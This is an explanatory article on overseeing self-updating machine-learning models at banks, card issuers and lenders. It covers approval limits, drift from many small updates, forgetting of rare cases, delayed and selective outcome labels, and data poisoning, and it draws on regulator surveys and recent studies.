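# Human oversight of adaptive AI models in finance: monitoring, intervention triggers and model drift

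## Adaptive models in finance and the limits within which they are approved

Human oversight of adaptive AI models in finance means keeping machine-learning models at banks, insurers and trading firms within the behaviour the firm tested and authorised, even as they change. A machine-learning model is a formula whose numbers, called parameters, a computer has fitted to past examples. An adaptive model is one whose parameters or behaviour change after deployment, because staff retrain it, software recalibrates it automatically, or it learns continuously from the cases it handles. Overseeing such a model means measuring how far it has moved from its authorised behaviour, and deciding when a named person must review it and what that person may do.

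The difficulty arises because staff at financial firms examine and approve a model at a single point in time, which suits a model that doesn't change. A fraud model that refits itself every night will have been refitted 365 times by the end of its first year after approval.

### What the models do

Many models in finance estimate the probability of an outcome $y$ from what the firm knows about a case, $x$. In credit scoring, $x$ might be an applicant's income and payment history, and $y = 1$ if the applicant later defaults. The model produces a score $f(x)$, which estimates $P(y=1 \mid x)$, the probability that an applicant with those characteristics will default. A separate rule turns the score into a decision, for example by refusing anyone whose score is above a cut-off. Fraud detection works the same way, except that the case is a card payment and the firm has a fraction of a second to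 decide. Trading models forecast price movements, or split a large order into smaller ones to minimize its effect on the price.

A model can learn only from outcomes that are already known, so trading models can adapt fastest and credit models slowest. A trading firm can compare a forecast with the actual price within seconds or days. A card issuer may wait weeks for a customer to notice a strange payment and dispute it, and a lender may wait a year or more to see who defaults.

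Supervisors define "model" fairly narrowly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US banking agencies, defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. For example, "decline every payment on a card reported stolen" is not a model, though a working fraud system usually contains many such rules alongside the model.

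### From development to approval

The US agencies describe model development as starting with a clear statement of purpose, which guides the choice of data, method and tests. Developers test the model on cases and time periods outside the training data. The model then goes through validation, which is independent testing of whether it works as intended and where its limits lie. The results also inform a judgement about the range of performance the bank will accept. That judgement depends on the firm's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk its board has said it will accept. For a card issuer, this includes a trade-off between fraud losses and declining honest customers' payments.

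*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes how one bank approves a model that decides on credit-limit increases. The bank chose a statistical model over deep learning so that staff could interpret its decisions. Its analytics team writes a document called a model card, which covers the completeness and balance of the training data, how scores become decisions, and tests for discrimination. The team looks most closely at customers near the threshold, where a small difference turns a refusal into an increase. It does so because an early credit-limit model at a bank in the study changed its decisions unexpectedly when inputs changed only slightly. The model goes live only after an independent model-risk unit has reviewed the document and internal audit has then checked that everyone followed the steps.

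The same article describes a simpler test. Before deploying a new lending model for mid-sized companies, a risk team ran 100 existing client files through it, and relationship managers compared its recommendations with their own. Where they differed, the model's developers investigated whether the difference reflected a real pattern or overfitting to quirks in the data. The bank approved the model once agreement was acceptable and staff understood the remaining disagreements, and it continued to review samples at intervals.

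Such a process produces a set of approved limits, which are the uses, data and range of behaviour for which the firm validated and authorised the model. The evidence behind those limits concerns only one version. If the lending model had refitted itself a week later, the 100 comparisons would still have been some evidence about the new version. The strength of that evidence would have depended on how much the model had changed, which nobody could have known without running the files again.

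Under the US guidance, validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it restricts the model's use or monitors it more closely. The frequency of validation can vary with the frequency and scope of model changes. The bank has to decide for itself how often a model that changes nightly needs a new validation.

### How much a model can change

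The least adaptive models are fixed. A traditional credit scorecard, for example, adds a set number of points for each year in a job and subtracts a set number for each missed payment, and those numbers don't change until staff build a new scorecard. Other models are retrained periodically. A lender might refit its default-prediction model once a year on recent loans and have the new version validated before it replaces the old one, so people can inspect each change.

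Dynamic recalibration removes the inspection between steps: software adjusts the model's parameters as new data arrive, without a fresh approval each time. The adjustment can be slight. A lender might leave its underlying score $s$ alone and let software update only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in the correction

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bs)}}$$

so that the average predicted probability of default $p$ keeps pace with the default rate the lender actually sees. Or the software might refit every number in the model.

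Continuous learning goes further and updates the model after each outcome or small batch of outcomes. If $\theta_t$ stands for the model's weights at step $t$ and $L$ for its error on the latest case, a common update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t; x_t, y_t)$$

which moves the weights a little in the direction that would have reduced that error. The step size $\eta$ controls how strongly the newest case counts. A fraud model built this way shifts whenever an investigator confirms or clears a payment.

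In reinforcement learning, a system learns without labelled right answers. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned higher rewards. A trading firm could train an order-execution system this way, basing the reward on how the sale price compares with the price when selling began. The system has to try actions other than its current best guess to find better ones, so if it keeps learning in the live market, it experiments with real money.

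Lanzolla and colleagues divide this range into bounded-learning and adaptive-learning systems. Bounded-learning systems operate within fixed rules and parameters; a credit-scoring model, for example, refines its estimates of risk without altering how income and payment history relate to each other. Adaptive-learning systems, such as algorithmic trading platforms and dynamic fraud-detection systems, add live data to their training data and revise those relations. Many generative models count as static under this scheme because they do not update during use, although their behaviour can change in other ways. The division is useful but coarse. The article cites fraud detection as a field where explicit logic and auditable outcomes make rules-based controls effective, and elsewhere as an example of adaptive learning. Both are right, since a firm can build a fraud model either way. It is also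 unclear where a credit model that a lender refits every year belongs. For oversight, it probably matters more whether a person approves each version before it replaces the previous one.

An imaginary card issuer handles a million payments a day. A fraud model scores each payment, and the issuer blocks those with the highest scores. At approval, the model blocks 1.0% of payments, or 10,000 a day. Every night the model retrains on recent payments and newly confirmed frauds, and the new version takes over before morning without anyone signing it off. Although this is technically frequent retraining, for control purposes it is dynamic recalibration, because validators examined only the first version.

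Gradient boosting is a method that adds together hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of AI use cases, more than any other type of model. A third of the firms surveyed used AI to detect fraud.

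### Three meanings of "original parameters"

A requirement that the issuer's model stay within its "original parameters" can mean different things to different people. To a modeller, the parameters are the weights, the numbers fitted in training. A validator is more likely to think of the range of behaviour that testing covered, such as a blocking rate near 1.0% and a tolerable share of honest customers among those blocked. A lawyer or business manager may think of the permitted use, which here is only to block suspicious card payments. The approved limits cover the validated behaviour, the permitted use and the kinds of data the model may take in, but not the weights.

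A model's weights can change completely without any significant effect. If the issuer trains its model on data up to Tuesday instead of Monday, many of the trees will split payments at different amounts or in a different order. Thousands of numbers in the model file will differ, but the scores may still be almost the same, in which case a customer at a till would notice no change.

The reverse case, in which an unchanged model is put to a new use, is more worrying. Suppose a manager sees that the fraud score also predicts which customers miss repayments, and starts using it to cut credit limits. The bank is now using the model for decisions that no validator considered, about an outcome the model was never built to predict. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. They recommend further analysis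 of the new use and its limitations, and a review of the existing controls.

A firm that wants an adaptive model has to approve a range of behaviour and a method of updating, and accept that the weights will change. It should be concerned about behaviour or use that nobody approved, whether or not a change in the weights caused it. Tying approval to the weights is simple, and an auditor can check it by comparing two files. But a card issuer that retrains its fraud model daily would then need 365 validations a year, or would have to stop retraining and let thieves work out what the model misses. The firm still needs to keep every version so that it can restore an earlier one.

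### Why fixed models decay too

Freezing the weights does not freeze the behaviour, because the world supplies the inputs. The joint distribution of cases and outcomes splits into two factors,

$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$$

and either can change. Data drift is a change in $P(x)$, the mix of cases that reach the model. Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between a case and its outcome. Model drift differs from both: it is a change in $f$ itself, caused by the model's own updates. (Practitioners often use "model drift" for any loss of accuracy, which blurs the difference between a world that has moved and a model that has.)

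The card issuer example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose nightly retraining is switched off, and 70% of payments take place in shops, where the model blocks 0.4% of them, while 30% take place online, where it blocks 2.4%. The overall rate is $0.7 \times 0.4\% + 0.3 \times 2.4\% = 1.0\%$. If customers then shift online until the shares are 40% and 60%, and nothing else changes, the rate becomes $0.4 \times 0.4\% + 0.6 \times 2.4\% = 1.6\%$, and the issuer blocks 16,000 payments a day instead of 10,000. The change is purely data drift, because the model treats each payment exactly as it did at approval, but the overall block rate is now well above the figure the validators saw.

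Concept drift can be harder to notice. Suppose thieves who used to buy expensive electronics with stolen card details switch to small grocery vouchers. Fraud makes up so little of all spending that $P(x)$ barely changes, but a small voucher purchase becomes far more likely to be fraudulent. The frozen model still blocks about 1.0% of payments but misses more of the fraud, so monitoring the blocking rate alone would not reveal the problem.

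The Covid-19 pandemic exposed banks' models to both kinds of drift at once. In a Bank of England survey from August 2020, around 35% of banks said that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*). Bholat et al. attributed this to large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders letting borrowers pause or reduce payments), which meant that both machine-learning and traditional models needed recalibrating. Forbearance could have this effect because a borrower on a payment holiday may show no new arrears, so a clean recent record no longer means quite what it did when the lender built the model.

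The survey covered 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?* (2021). The 35% figure therefore represents roughly nine banks. Banks could report a small or a large effect, but their answers do not show what the effect cost them. The published results also do not separate fixed models from self-updating ones. The best evidence that fixed models decayed is the remark about traditional models, few of which update themselves. The Bank's definitions are also looser than the ones above. It described concept drift as a change in "the statistical properties of the data", which could cover either factor.

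The Bank concluded that firms needed more continuous monitoring and validation in place of static tests. Around 35% of banks told Bholat and colleagues that the pandemic had raised their risk appetite for machine-learning projects. Adaptive models are an obvious answer to decay. A model that refitted itself nightly through the spring of 2020 would probably have caught up sooner, but it would have been fitting itself to conditions that no validator had tested.

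### How widely firms use AI, and how much they let it decide

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of the sector, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 86% of the 196 firms that responded were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators cautioned that the sample and scope had changed between surveys, so the rate of increase is uncertain.

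A smaller group of 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents, meaning AI systems that plan steps and take actions through software tools with little direction. About 80% had deployed them, mostly to support human decisions. At 46% of firms, agents could carry out actions within predefined rules. At 22%, certain actions needed human approval first, which is known as human-in-the-loop. Only 2% had agents that could start and finish actions with limited human involvement while they acted. Oversight of such agents is usually at most human-on-the-loop, meaning that a person watches the system act and can step in. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

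Large trading houses are just as wary. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The claim can hardly cover every algorithm these firms run, since automated systems have for decades placed orders without a person approving each one. It most likely concerns newer AI agents.

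The 2024 survey of 118 firms gives the more useful breakdown of automated decisions across all kinds of AI, including older predictive models. Firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of use cases, and the Bank of England classed 24% of those as semi-autonomous, with people handling critical or ambiguous decisions. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of use cases, and "automation with dynamic models" for another 2%. The last figure is the closest available to an official count of models like the card issuer's. It is a share of use cases, so it cannot be compared with the 2% of firms that had broadly autonomous agents in 2026. It also counts every use case equally, so a fraud model that screens a million payments a day counts the same as a tool that sorts a department's post.

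Firms have adopted written AI policies more widely than the checks that would make those policies work. DIGIT reported that in the 2026 survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half said they monitored their systems on an ongoing basis.

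## How a model that updates itself can leave its approved limits

In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, met firms to discuss machine-learning models. In the slides for the meeting, the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the PRA warned that models able to recalibrate dynamically can "quickly and cumulatively evolve beyond their validated risk appetite". The phrase "validated risk appetite" mixes two things, since boards set risk appetite and validators test models, but the PRA fairly clearly means that many small updates can take a model outside its approved limits before anyone at the firm notices.

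The PRA had found that firms monitor their more important models more often, but mostly set no numerical limits in their policies. It thought a six-month interval might be too long for a dynamic model, and suggested safeguards such as pre-approved fallback models that can take over. It gave no data or cases to support the warning, but small changes would add up to a large one if they tended to go in the same direction.

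### How small updates add up

When the card issuer's fraud model is approved, it blocks 1.0% of payments. Suppose the issuer adds an automatic test to the nightly retraining. Software runs the old and new versions on the same million payments from the day before, and accepts the new version only if its blocking rate is within 0.05 percentage points of the old one's. If the old version blocks 10,000 of those payments, the new one may block from 9,500 to 10,500. Because both versions score the same payments, a change in customers' spending cannot by itself make the new version fail the test.

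Let $b_0$ be the blocking rate at approval and $d_i$ the change that night $i$'s update causes. After $n$ nights the rate is

$$b_n = b_0 + d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n$$

If the nightly changes have an average of $m$, the expected total change is $nm$. If they also vary around that average with a standard deviation of $s$, independently from night to night, then their variances add up to $ns^2$, and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of that. The total change is therefore roughly

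$$nm \pm s\sqrt{n}$$

The steady part of the shift grows in proportion to the number of nights, while the random part grows much more slowly. A steady shift of 0.01 percentage points a night is a fifth of what the test allows, so every new version passes. But after 90 nights, the share of payments the model blocks has risen from 1.0% to 1.9%, which is 9,000 more in every million. If the nightly shifts were the same size but purely random, they would typically add up to about 0.1 percentage points.

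| Nights since approval | Steady shift of 0.01 points | Random shifts of about 0.01 points | Largest rise the test allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3% | 1.0% ± 0.05 | 2.5% |
| 90 | 1.9% | 1.0% ± 0.09 | 5.5% |
| 182 | 2.8% | 1.0% ± 0.13 | 10.1% |
| 365 | 4.7% | 1.0% ± 0.19 | 19.3% |

The 182-night row is relevant to the PRA's remark about six-month monitoring because it shows that the blocking rate could nearly triple between two half-yearly reviews, even if the model passed every nightly test. The test limits only how fast the rate can change, so capping the total change since approval would require a separate limit.

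A steady shift can also be invisible at first. Suppose the nightly changes have a mean of $m = 0.005$ points and a standard deviation of $s = 0.02$. On any one night the steady part is a quarter of the size of the random part, and someone looking at a week of results would probably not notice it. After $n$ nights the steady part adds up to $nm$ and the random part typically to $s\sqrt{n}$, so the two are equal after $(s/m)^2 = 16$ nights. By night 90 the steady part has reached 0.45 points, compared with about 0.19 for the random part.

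A common way of retraining can move a model in the same direction every night for three months. Suppose the issuer trains on the latest 90 days of payments. Each night the software adds one day and drops the oldest, so consecutive versions share almost 99% of their data. If thieves suddenly change their methods in a way that would eventually raise the model's blocking rate by 0.9 points, the rate rises by about 0.01 points a night for 90 nights. Feedback from the model's own decisions can also push it steadily in one direction.

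The random part, however, is often smaller than the formula suggests. It grows with $\sqrt{n}$ when each update starts from the previous version, as in continuous learning. When software refits the model from scratch each night, the previous night's random error does not carry over. If $e_t$ is the random error in night $t$'s blocking rate, the random part of the total change after $n$ nights is only $e_n - e_0$, because the errors from the nights in between cancel out.

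A rate of 1.9% lies outside the range that validators examined. It may be about right if fraud has doubled, but if fraud has not risen, nearly all of the 9,000 extra blocked payments belong to honest customers. Someone at the issuer ought to decide whether to accept that, but under this test nobody would make the decision.

In *PDx*, Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) simulated a year of monthly updates to a model that predicts defaults on personal loans from LendingClub, a US lending platform. The version trained just before the eleventh month predicted better than the first, but it used a different number of variables and ranked their importance differently. A validator who knew the original model well would have had an outdated picture of the new one within a year.

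In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied explanations that list the inputs that contributed most to a score. On IEEE-CIS, a public payments dataset, explanations made for an older model described a retrained model's decisions less faithfully than fresh explanations did. The gap stayed about the same over four successive periods rather than growing.

### Losing rare cases

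Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of neural networks to rapidly and drastically lose earlier learning when they train on something new. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) traces the name to the researchers McCloskey and Cohen, who called the forgetting "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than in people. It happens because a network stores everything it learns in one shared set of weights. An update that reduces the error on tonight's payments also changes weights that produce the scores for last winter's payments, and the basic update rule does not protect those older scores.

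Models made of decision trees can lose old cases in a simpler way, because the firm deletes the examples from the training data. Suppose a gift-card scam appears every December. With a 90-day training window, the last December payments drop out by the end of March, so the model in use the following December was trained without any examples of the scam. Monitoring is unlikely to reveal the loss before then, because no such frauds occur from January to November.

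In credit, the rare case may be a recession. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, note that mortgage default rates rose tenfold during the housing crisis of 2008. A model trained only on the few good years before the crisis would have had almost no examples of such conditions.

Few studies have directly measured forgetting in financial models. In *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection*, Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues compared six strategies and 13 models on more than 50 million online payments. They also devised a chart of each model's plasticity (how well it picks up new patterns) and stability (how well it keeps old ones), for settings where confirmation of fraud arrives late. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025), a review, reports that fine-tuning seemed to avoid forgetting best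 in one of the first studies to measure it in card fraud, almost certainly the one by Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the existing model on new data, which one would expect to cause forgetting. The review found little other research on the question.

The LendingClub experiment by Amed and colleagues offers indirect evidence of forgetting. As new loans came in, they updated one version of a neural network on all the loans so far and another on only the most recent ones. They compared models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays; guessing would score 0.5. The version that kept the old loans did better in every month from the second to the twelfth, and finished at 0.685 against 0.670. It also had more loans to learn from, so forgetting may not fully explain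 the gap.

For a gradient-boosting model on US small-business loans, the order was mostly reversed, with the version that dropped old loans doing better in nine of the eleven quarters after the first. Old data can make predictions worse, a possibility that *Time Series Feature Redundancy Paradox* (2025) also raises for mortgage defaults.

In simulations that also used LendingClub loans, *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) found that a model that updated after every loan was 71.5% accurate after a shift in the data. Accuracy was 70.2% when software also rebuilt the model at intervals from a small store of recent loans. Dasari attributes the difference to rebuilds that "briefly discard accumulated knowledge", but it is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about two points.

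On this evidence, forgetting reduces the average performance of financial models only slightly. But the average is a poor guide, because the cases a firm most needs its model to remember are too rare to affect it.

### Overreacting to recent data

A model that adapts quickly has to rely on small amounts of recent data. *SR-Fraud* (2026) reports the weekly number of confirmed frauds in a sample from a live payment system over nine weeks: 48, 86, 73, 38, 73, 67, 90, 235 and 103. If frauds were independent, a weekly count averaging 90 would usually vary by about $\sqrt{90}$, or 9 to 10. The jump to 235 was therefore a real burst rather than chance, but it was mostly over a week later. A model trained mainly on the eighth week would have predicted more than twice as much fraud as occurred in the ninth.

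Random noise matters more within small groups. A merchant whose customers report four frauds in an average week will often see two or six. If the model adjusts fully to each week's figure, honest customers' payments to that merchant will go through one week and fail the next. A longer training window, or a smaller step size $\eta$ in continuous learning, reduces these swings but also slows the model's response to real changes.

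An update can also make a model worse. In the final quarter of Amed and colleagues' small-business experiment, the newly trained gradient-boosting model scored an AUC of 0.905, while the previous quarter's version scored 0.948 on the same loans. This is only one quarter, and the cause is unclear. Their procedure treated each new version as a challenger model, comparing it with the live one on recent loans held back from training, and it kept the older version. The card issuer's nightly test might not have caught such a decline, because two versions can block the same number of payments even when one blocks the wrong ones.

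Some firms use software to decide how much past data is still relevant. A common method, ADWIN, compares older and newer stretches of data and drops the older stretch when their averages differ by more than chance would explain. It can raise false alarms on fraud data, because frauds are so rare that the model's error rate fluctuates even when nothing has changed. When Dasari used ADWIN to trigger retraining on the IEEE-CIS payments, false alarms used up the entire allowance of retrains in 51 of 54 trial set-ups.

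Defaults that take years to happen cause a subtler error. When a lender retrains on recent loans, it usually labels every loan that hasn't defaulted yet as good. Suppose 5% of a year's mortgages will default within seven years, but only 30% of those defaults have happened so far. The lender then observes a default rate of $0.3 \times 5\% = 1.5\%$, so the loans look much safer than they are.

Yin and colleagues tested models trained on such provisional labels, using data on 4.2 million mortgages. The models predicted default rates that were too low for the six youngest years of lending, with a median error of 59–66%. They also proved that ADWIN and similar methods get worse with more data. With enough data, the software detects that the youngest loans differ from the rest, although they differ only in age. It then discards the older loans, whose outcomes are the most complete.

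The remedy is to count each group of loans in proportion to the share of its outcomes that should have appeared by now. If $S_j$ is the number of defaults seen so far in group $j$, $m_j$ is that expected share and $n$ is the number of loans in each group, the corrected default rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_j S_j}{n \sum_j m_j}$$

Corrections for maturity cut the error in predicted mortgage default rates by more than half after 2012, and by 18–42% during the crisis, from 2006 to 2012. The smaller gain in the crisis makes sense, because the expected shares come from older loans and are wrong if borrowers start to default sooner or later than before.

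The card issuer has the same problem on a scale of weeks, because customers have not yet disputed almost all of yesterday's frauds. If validators tested the first version on data with complete outcomes, but nightly retraining uses data with incomplete outcomes, the model will become more lenient soon after approval. If the delay in disputes is constant, the error should level off, unless the software keeps shortening the training window.

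### Corrupted and poisoned data

Training data can also be bad without an attacker's involvement. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at the Royal Bank of Canada to detect fraudulent cheque deposits. When a client's history is missing, the software fills the gaps with zeros and still produces a score, which is reasonable when a deposit can't wait. But if a bank later retrained a model on such records, the model would learn from the zeros as if they were the clients' real history. In a system that retrains every night, a broken data feed could affect the model before anyone repaired the feed.

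Data poisoning is the deliberate version, in which someone contaminates a firm's training data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, describes attackers reversing the default labels on selected borrowers or inserting fraudulent transactions that look harmless. A card thief may not need access to the issuer's systems. The thief could use cards they control to make a series of purchases at the kind of shop where they later plan to use stolen ones. Nobody disputes the purchases, so the issuer records them as legitimate and retrains on them. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a similar risk in market surveillance at Nasdaq, where traders may adapt their illicit behaviour to exploit what the model has learned.

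*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) measured the effect of data poisoning on a model that detects fraudulent insurance claims. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%, and the share of frauds the model caught fell from 88% to 47%. A drop that large would be hard to miss once outcomes were known, so a careful attacker would probably avoid causing one.

A targeted attack is more worrying because it changes the model's answer for a chosen case and leaves the rest unchanged. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested how often between one and five planted rows could do this. On a credit dataset, one row succeeded every time against a random forest, a model that averages many separate decision trees. Against CatBoost, a version of the gradient boosting common at UK firms, one row worked 20% of the time, three rows 85% and five rows 97%.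 Against logistic regression, the simplest of these models, the attack worked in no more than 5% of cases.

The simpler model resisted because each row only slightly influences a formula that must fit all the data, whereas a tree can create a small branch for a few unusual cases. That flexibility also makes tree-based models good at detecting new fraud patterns. The card issuer's nightly test would offer no protection, since a change in the score of one kind of payment barely changes the overall blocking rate.

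The survey describes poisoned associations as very hard to isolate and remove, with effects that last as long as the model is in use. That is true of a fixed model and probably of one that learns continuously. A model automatically refitted from scratch on a 90-day window is a partial exception, because the planted rows drop out after 90 days unless the attacker adds more. Frequent retraining lets bad data in sooner but can also speed up its removal.

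### Inputs that validation never covered

A model can also leave its approved limits when it scores cases unlike those in its tests. For example, if the largest payment in a decision tree's training data was £5,000, the tree cannot split payments above that amount, so the amount itself has the same effect on the score at £6,000 as at £60,000. The original tests cannot show whether the resulting scores are acceptable. According to the Bank of England slides, routine validation may also miss this weakness, because the training and test cases usually come from the same sample.

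Xu and colleagues measured the effect of a milder change. They tested a gradient-boosting model on a set of clients of whom 5.6% had held their accounts for less than 18 months, then on a set where the share was 20.7%. New accounts have little history, and fraudsters like to exploit them. The model caught 83 of 88 frauds in the first test and 79 of 88 in the second, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.60% to 0.72%. The data were synthetic, and the researchers warn that their figures are probably better than a bank would achieve on real clients.

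The loss was modest, and it came from a model that did not change between the two tests. Retraining would probably have reduced the loss, but it creates a different problem for oversight. Suppose the card issuer launches a card for teenagers. A fixed model might score their payments so badly that complaints would force a review. A model that retrains every night begins to learn from those payments within days, and its scores may soon look sensible. The issuer is then using the model on a group for which nobody has validated it, with no obvious errors to prompt a review.

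### Updating compared with leaving the model alone

A firm that freezes its model after approval exchanges one risk for another, because a fixed model becomes outdated. Several recent studies, including the work on loans and payments above, compare fixed and updated models on financial data. In *FinSMART*, Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2026) tested a language model that rates news articles as good or bad for a company's shares and trades on the result. One version stopped learning at the end of 2018, while another retrained every six months.

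| Study | Data | Updating | Measure | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amed and colleagues | US personal loans | Monthly, after 12 months | AUC | 0.679 | 0.701 |
| Amed and colleagues | US small-business loans | Quarterly, after 12 quarters | AUC | 0.889 | 0.948 |
| Amed and colleagues | Indian two-wheeler loans | Monthly, after 12 months | AUC | 0.599 | 0.628 |
| Dasari | US personal loans, with added drift | At fixed intervals | Accuracy after the shift | 48.9% | 70.4% |
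| Ozechi | IEEE-CIS payments | Once per period, last period shown | F1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Iacovides and colleagues | US shares, 2019 to mid-2021 | Every six months | Total return | 265% | 406% |

(F1 combines the share of frauds a model catches with the share of its alerts that are correct, and ranges from 0 to 1.)

Updating did better in every row, but the largest gaps are the least reliable. Dasari's frozen model did worse than a coin toss partly because the experiment added artificial changes on top of the real ones. The trading returns come from one unusual period that included the Covid-19 crash, and their formula leaves out trading costs even though the portfolio opened and closed its positions daily.

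The credit results of Amed and colleagues are the most convincing, because the gains were moderate and came from three kinds of loan, and because they tested each model on later loans. Updating slowed the decline but did not always stop it. The updated model for two-wheeler loans, for example, fell from 0.657 to 0.628. The updated models also had an advantage that the card issuer's model lacks, since a new version replaced the old one only after beating it on recent data.

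Ozechi's results suggest that whether a model goes stale depends on its type. In each period, 54% to 70% of the inputs had shifted significantly, with no detectable concept drift. A frozen model trained without fraud labels to flag unusual payments got steadily worse, while a random forest trained on labelled frauds showed no significant loss of performance on the same payments. Retraining the random forest because the inputs had shifted would have introduced the risks of an update for little benefit.

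In other cases, too, leaving the model alone did as well or better. When Amed and colleagues retrained their neural network for personal loans on a moving window, it did worse than the frozen version in seven of the first nine months. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) found that weekly or monthly retraining barely changed revenue in a German market where power companies bid to supply reserve electricity, and that some models earned less. The new data could add little to what the models already had.

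Models also lose accuracy at different speeds in closely related markets. *Multi-Credit Calibration via Elastically Stopped Lévy Processes* (2026) tracked the errors of models that price credit indices, which measure the cost of insuring against default by a group of companies. One standard model's typical error on a high-yield index, which covers riskier companies, rose by about 11% between the first and third months after fitting, but its error on an investment-grade index did not rise.

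For models that stay fixed between retrains, Dasari found that retraining on a simple schedule worked better than retraining when errors rose or a drift alarm went off, whether the change was sudden or gradual. The error trigger often used up its allowed retrains on noise before the real change arrived, and the drift alarm missed gradual changes. When conditions switched back and forth, the error trigger did slightly better than the schedule, though the difference could have been chance. When the model updated after every loan, the choice of schedule made no difference, but the experiment supplied each loan's outcome immediately, which never happens in real lending.

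Retraining when performance falls can have the same weakness as the issuer's nightly test. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an e-commerce risk system that retrains when the seven-day average of its main performance measure drops 5% below its level after the previous update. In the reported case, performance rose for about a week after retraining. But the baseline resets with each update, so the trigger doesn't measure the total decline since the start. If each update left performance 2% below its level after the previous one, performance after ten updates would be $0.98^{10} \approx 82\%$ of its original level.

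A firm can also update a model without discarding old data. *A Set-Sequence Model for Time Series* (2025) refitted a mortgage-risk model every year and gave older data gradually less weight, halving it every 24 months. This worked better than not retraining. It should also reduce the risk of forgetting, although data from a recession 16 years ago would keep less than half a percent of its original weight.

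Updating is most likely to help when the relation between cases and outcomes has changed, outcomes arrive quickly, and there are enough of them to learn from. A slower schedule looks safer where outcomes take years or the important cases are rare. The card issuer falls in between, because fraud changes fast but disputes take weeks. None of these comparisons covers a fraud model that retrains every night on incomplete outcomes and goes live without anyone checking it. Xu and colleagues caution that frequent retraining can degrade a fraud model and propose that people approve each retrain, but they had not yet put a retraining system into use. The issuer could gather evidence by scoring each day's payments with both the approved version and the live one, then comparing the results once the disputes have come in.

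## How models change the data they learn from

Once a financial model is in use, its decisions help shape the data that later versions are trained on. A lender sees repayments only from people it approved, and thieves stop using methods that a card issuer blocks. Studies that compare frozen and updated models on old loans, payments and share prices miss this effect, because the models' decisions cannot change data that has already been recorded.

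### Outcomes that a lender never sees

Training data have *selective labels* when they contain outcomes for only a selected part of the population, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains. In lending, the existing model usually determines much of that selection.

Suppose a lender earns £100 on each loan a customer repays and loses £1,000 on each default. It breaks even when one borrower in 11 (9.1%) defaults, so it approves any group whose predicted default rate is below that. It has made only 20 loans to self-employed people and 20 to students, and both samples happen to be misleading. It receives 1,000 applications a year from each group, and all defaults appear within the year.

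| Group | Early defaults | True default rate | Decision | Defaults in the next year | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 4 of 20 (20%) | 6% | Decline | No loans, so no data | 20% |
| Students | 1 of 20 (5%) | 20% | Approve | 200 of 1,000 | 19.7% |

The mistake about students costs the lender £120,000, but it is corrected within a year because the losses show up in the data. The mistake about the self-employed can last forever. Each year the lender refuses loans to 940 self-employed people who would have repaid, and loses only £34,000 in profit. Retraining more often doesn't help, because refused applicants produce no repayment data to train on.

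Ordinary tests are unlikely to expose the error either, because the lender can test its model only on customers it approved. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that these are the applicants the model rated safest, so such tests overstate how well it would do on everyone who applies.

One remedy is reject inference, which fills in the missing outcomes with guesses. The simplest version scores declined applicants with the existing model and labels those above a cut-off as defaulters. If the lender did this with its 9.1% cut-off, it would invent 1,000 defaults from a guess based on 20 loans. Another version, parcelling, sorts declined applicants into score bands and lets staff choose a default rate for each band, normally higher than the rate among approved customers with similar scores. A higher rate would not help the self-employed, who default less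 often than their scores predict.

Kozodoi and colleagues could test reject inference methods properly because their data, from a company making very small loans, included some loans approved at random. They concluded that reject inference had only "modest potential" to improve a credit model. Improving how the model was evaluated helped more. Their evaluation method repeatedly draws plausible outcomes for the declined applicants, based on prior beliefs about how many would default, and averages the model's performance over the draws. Using it to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

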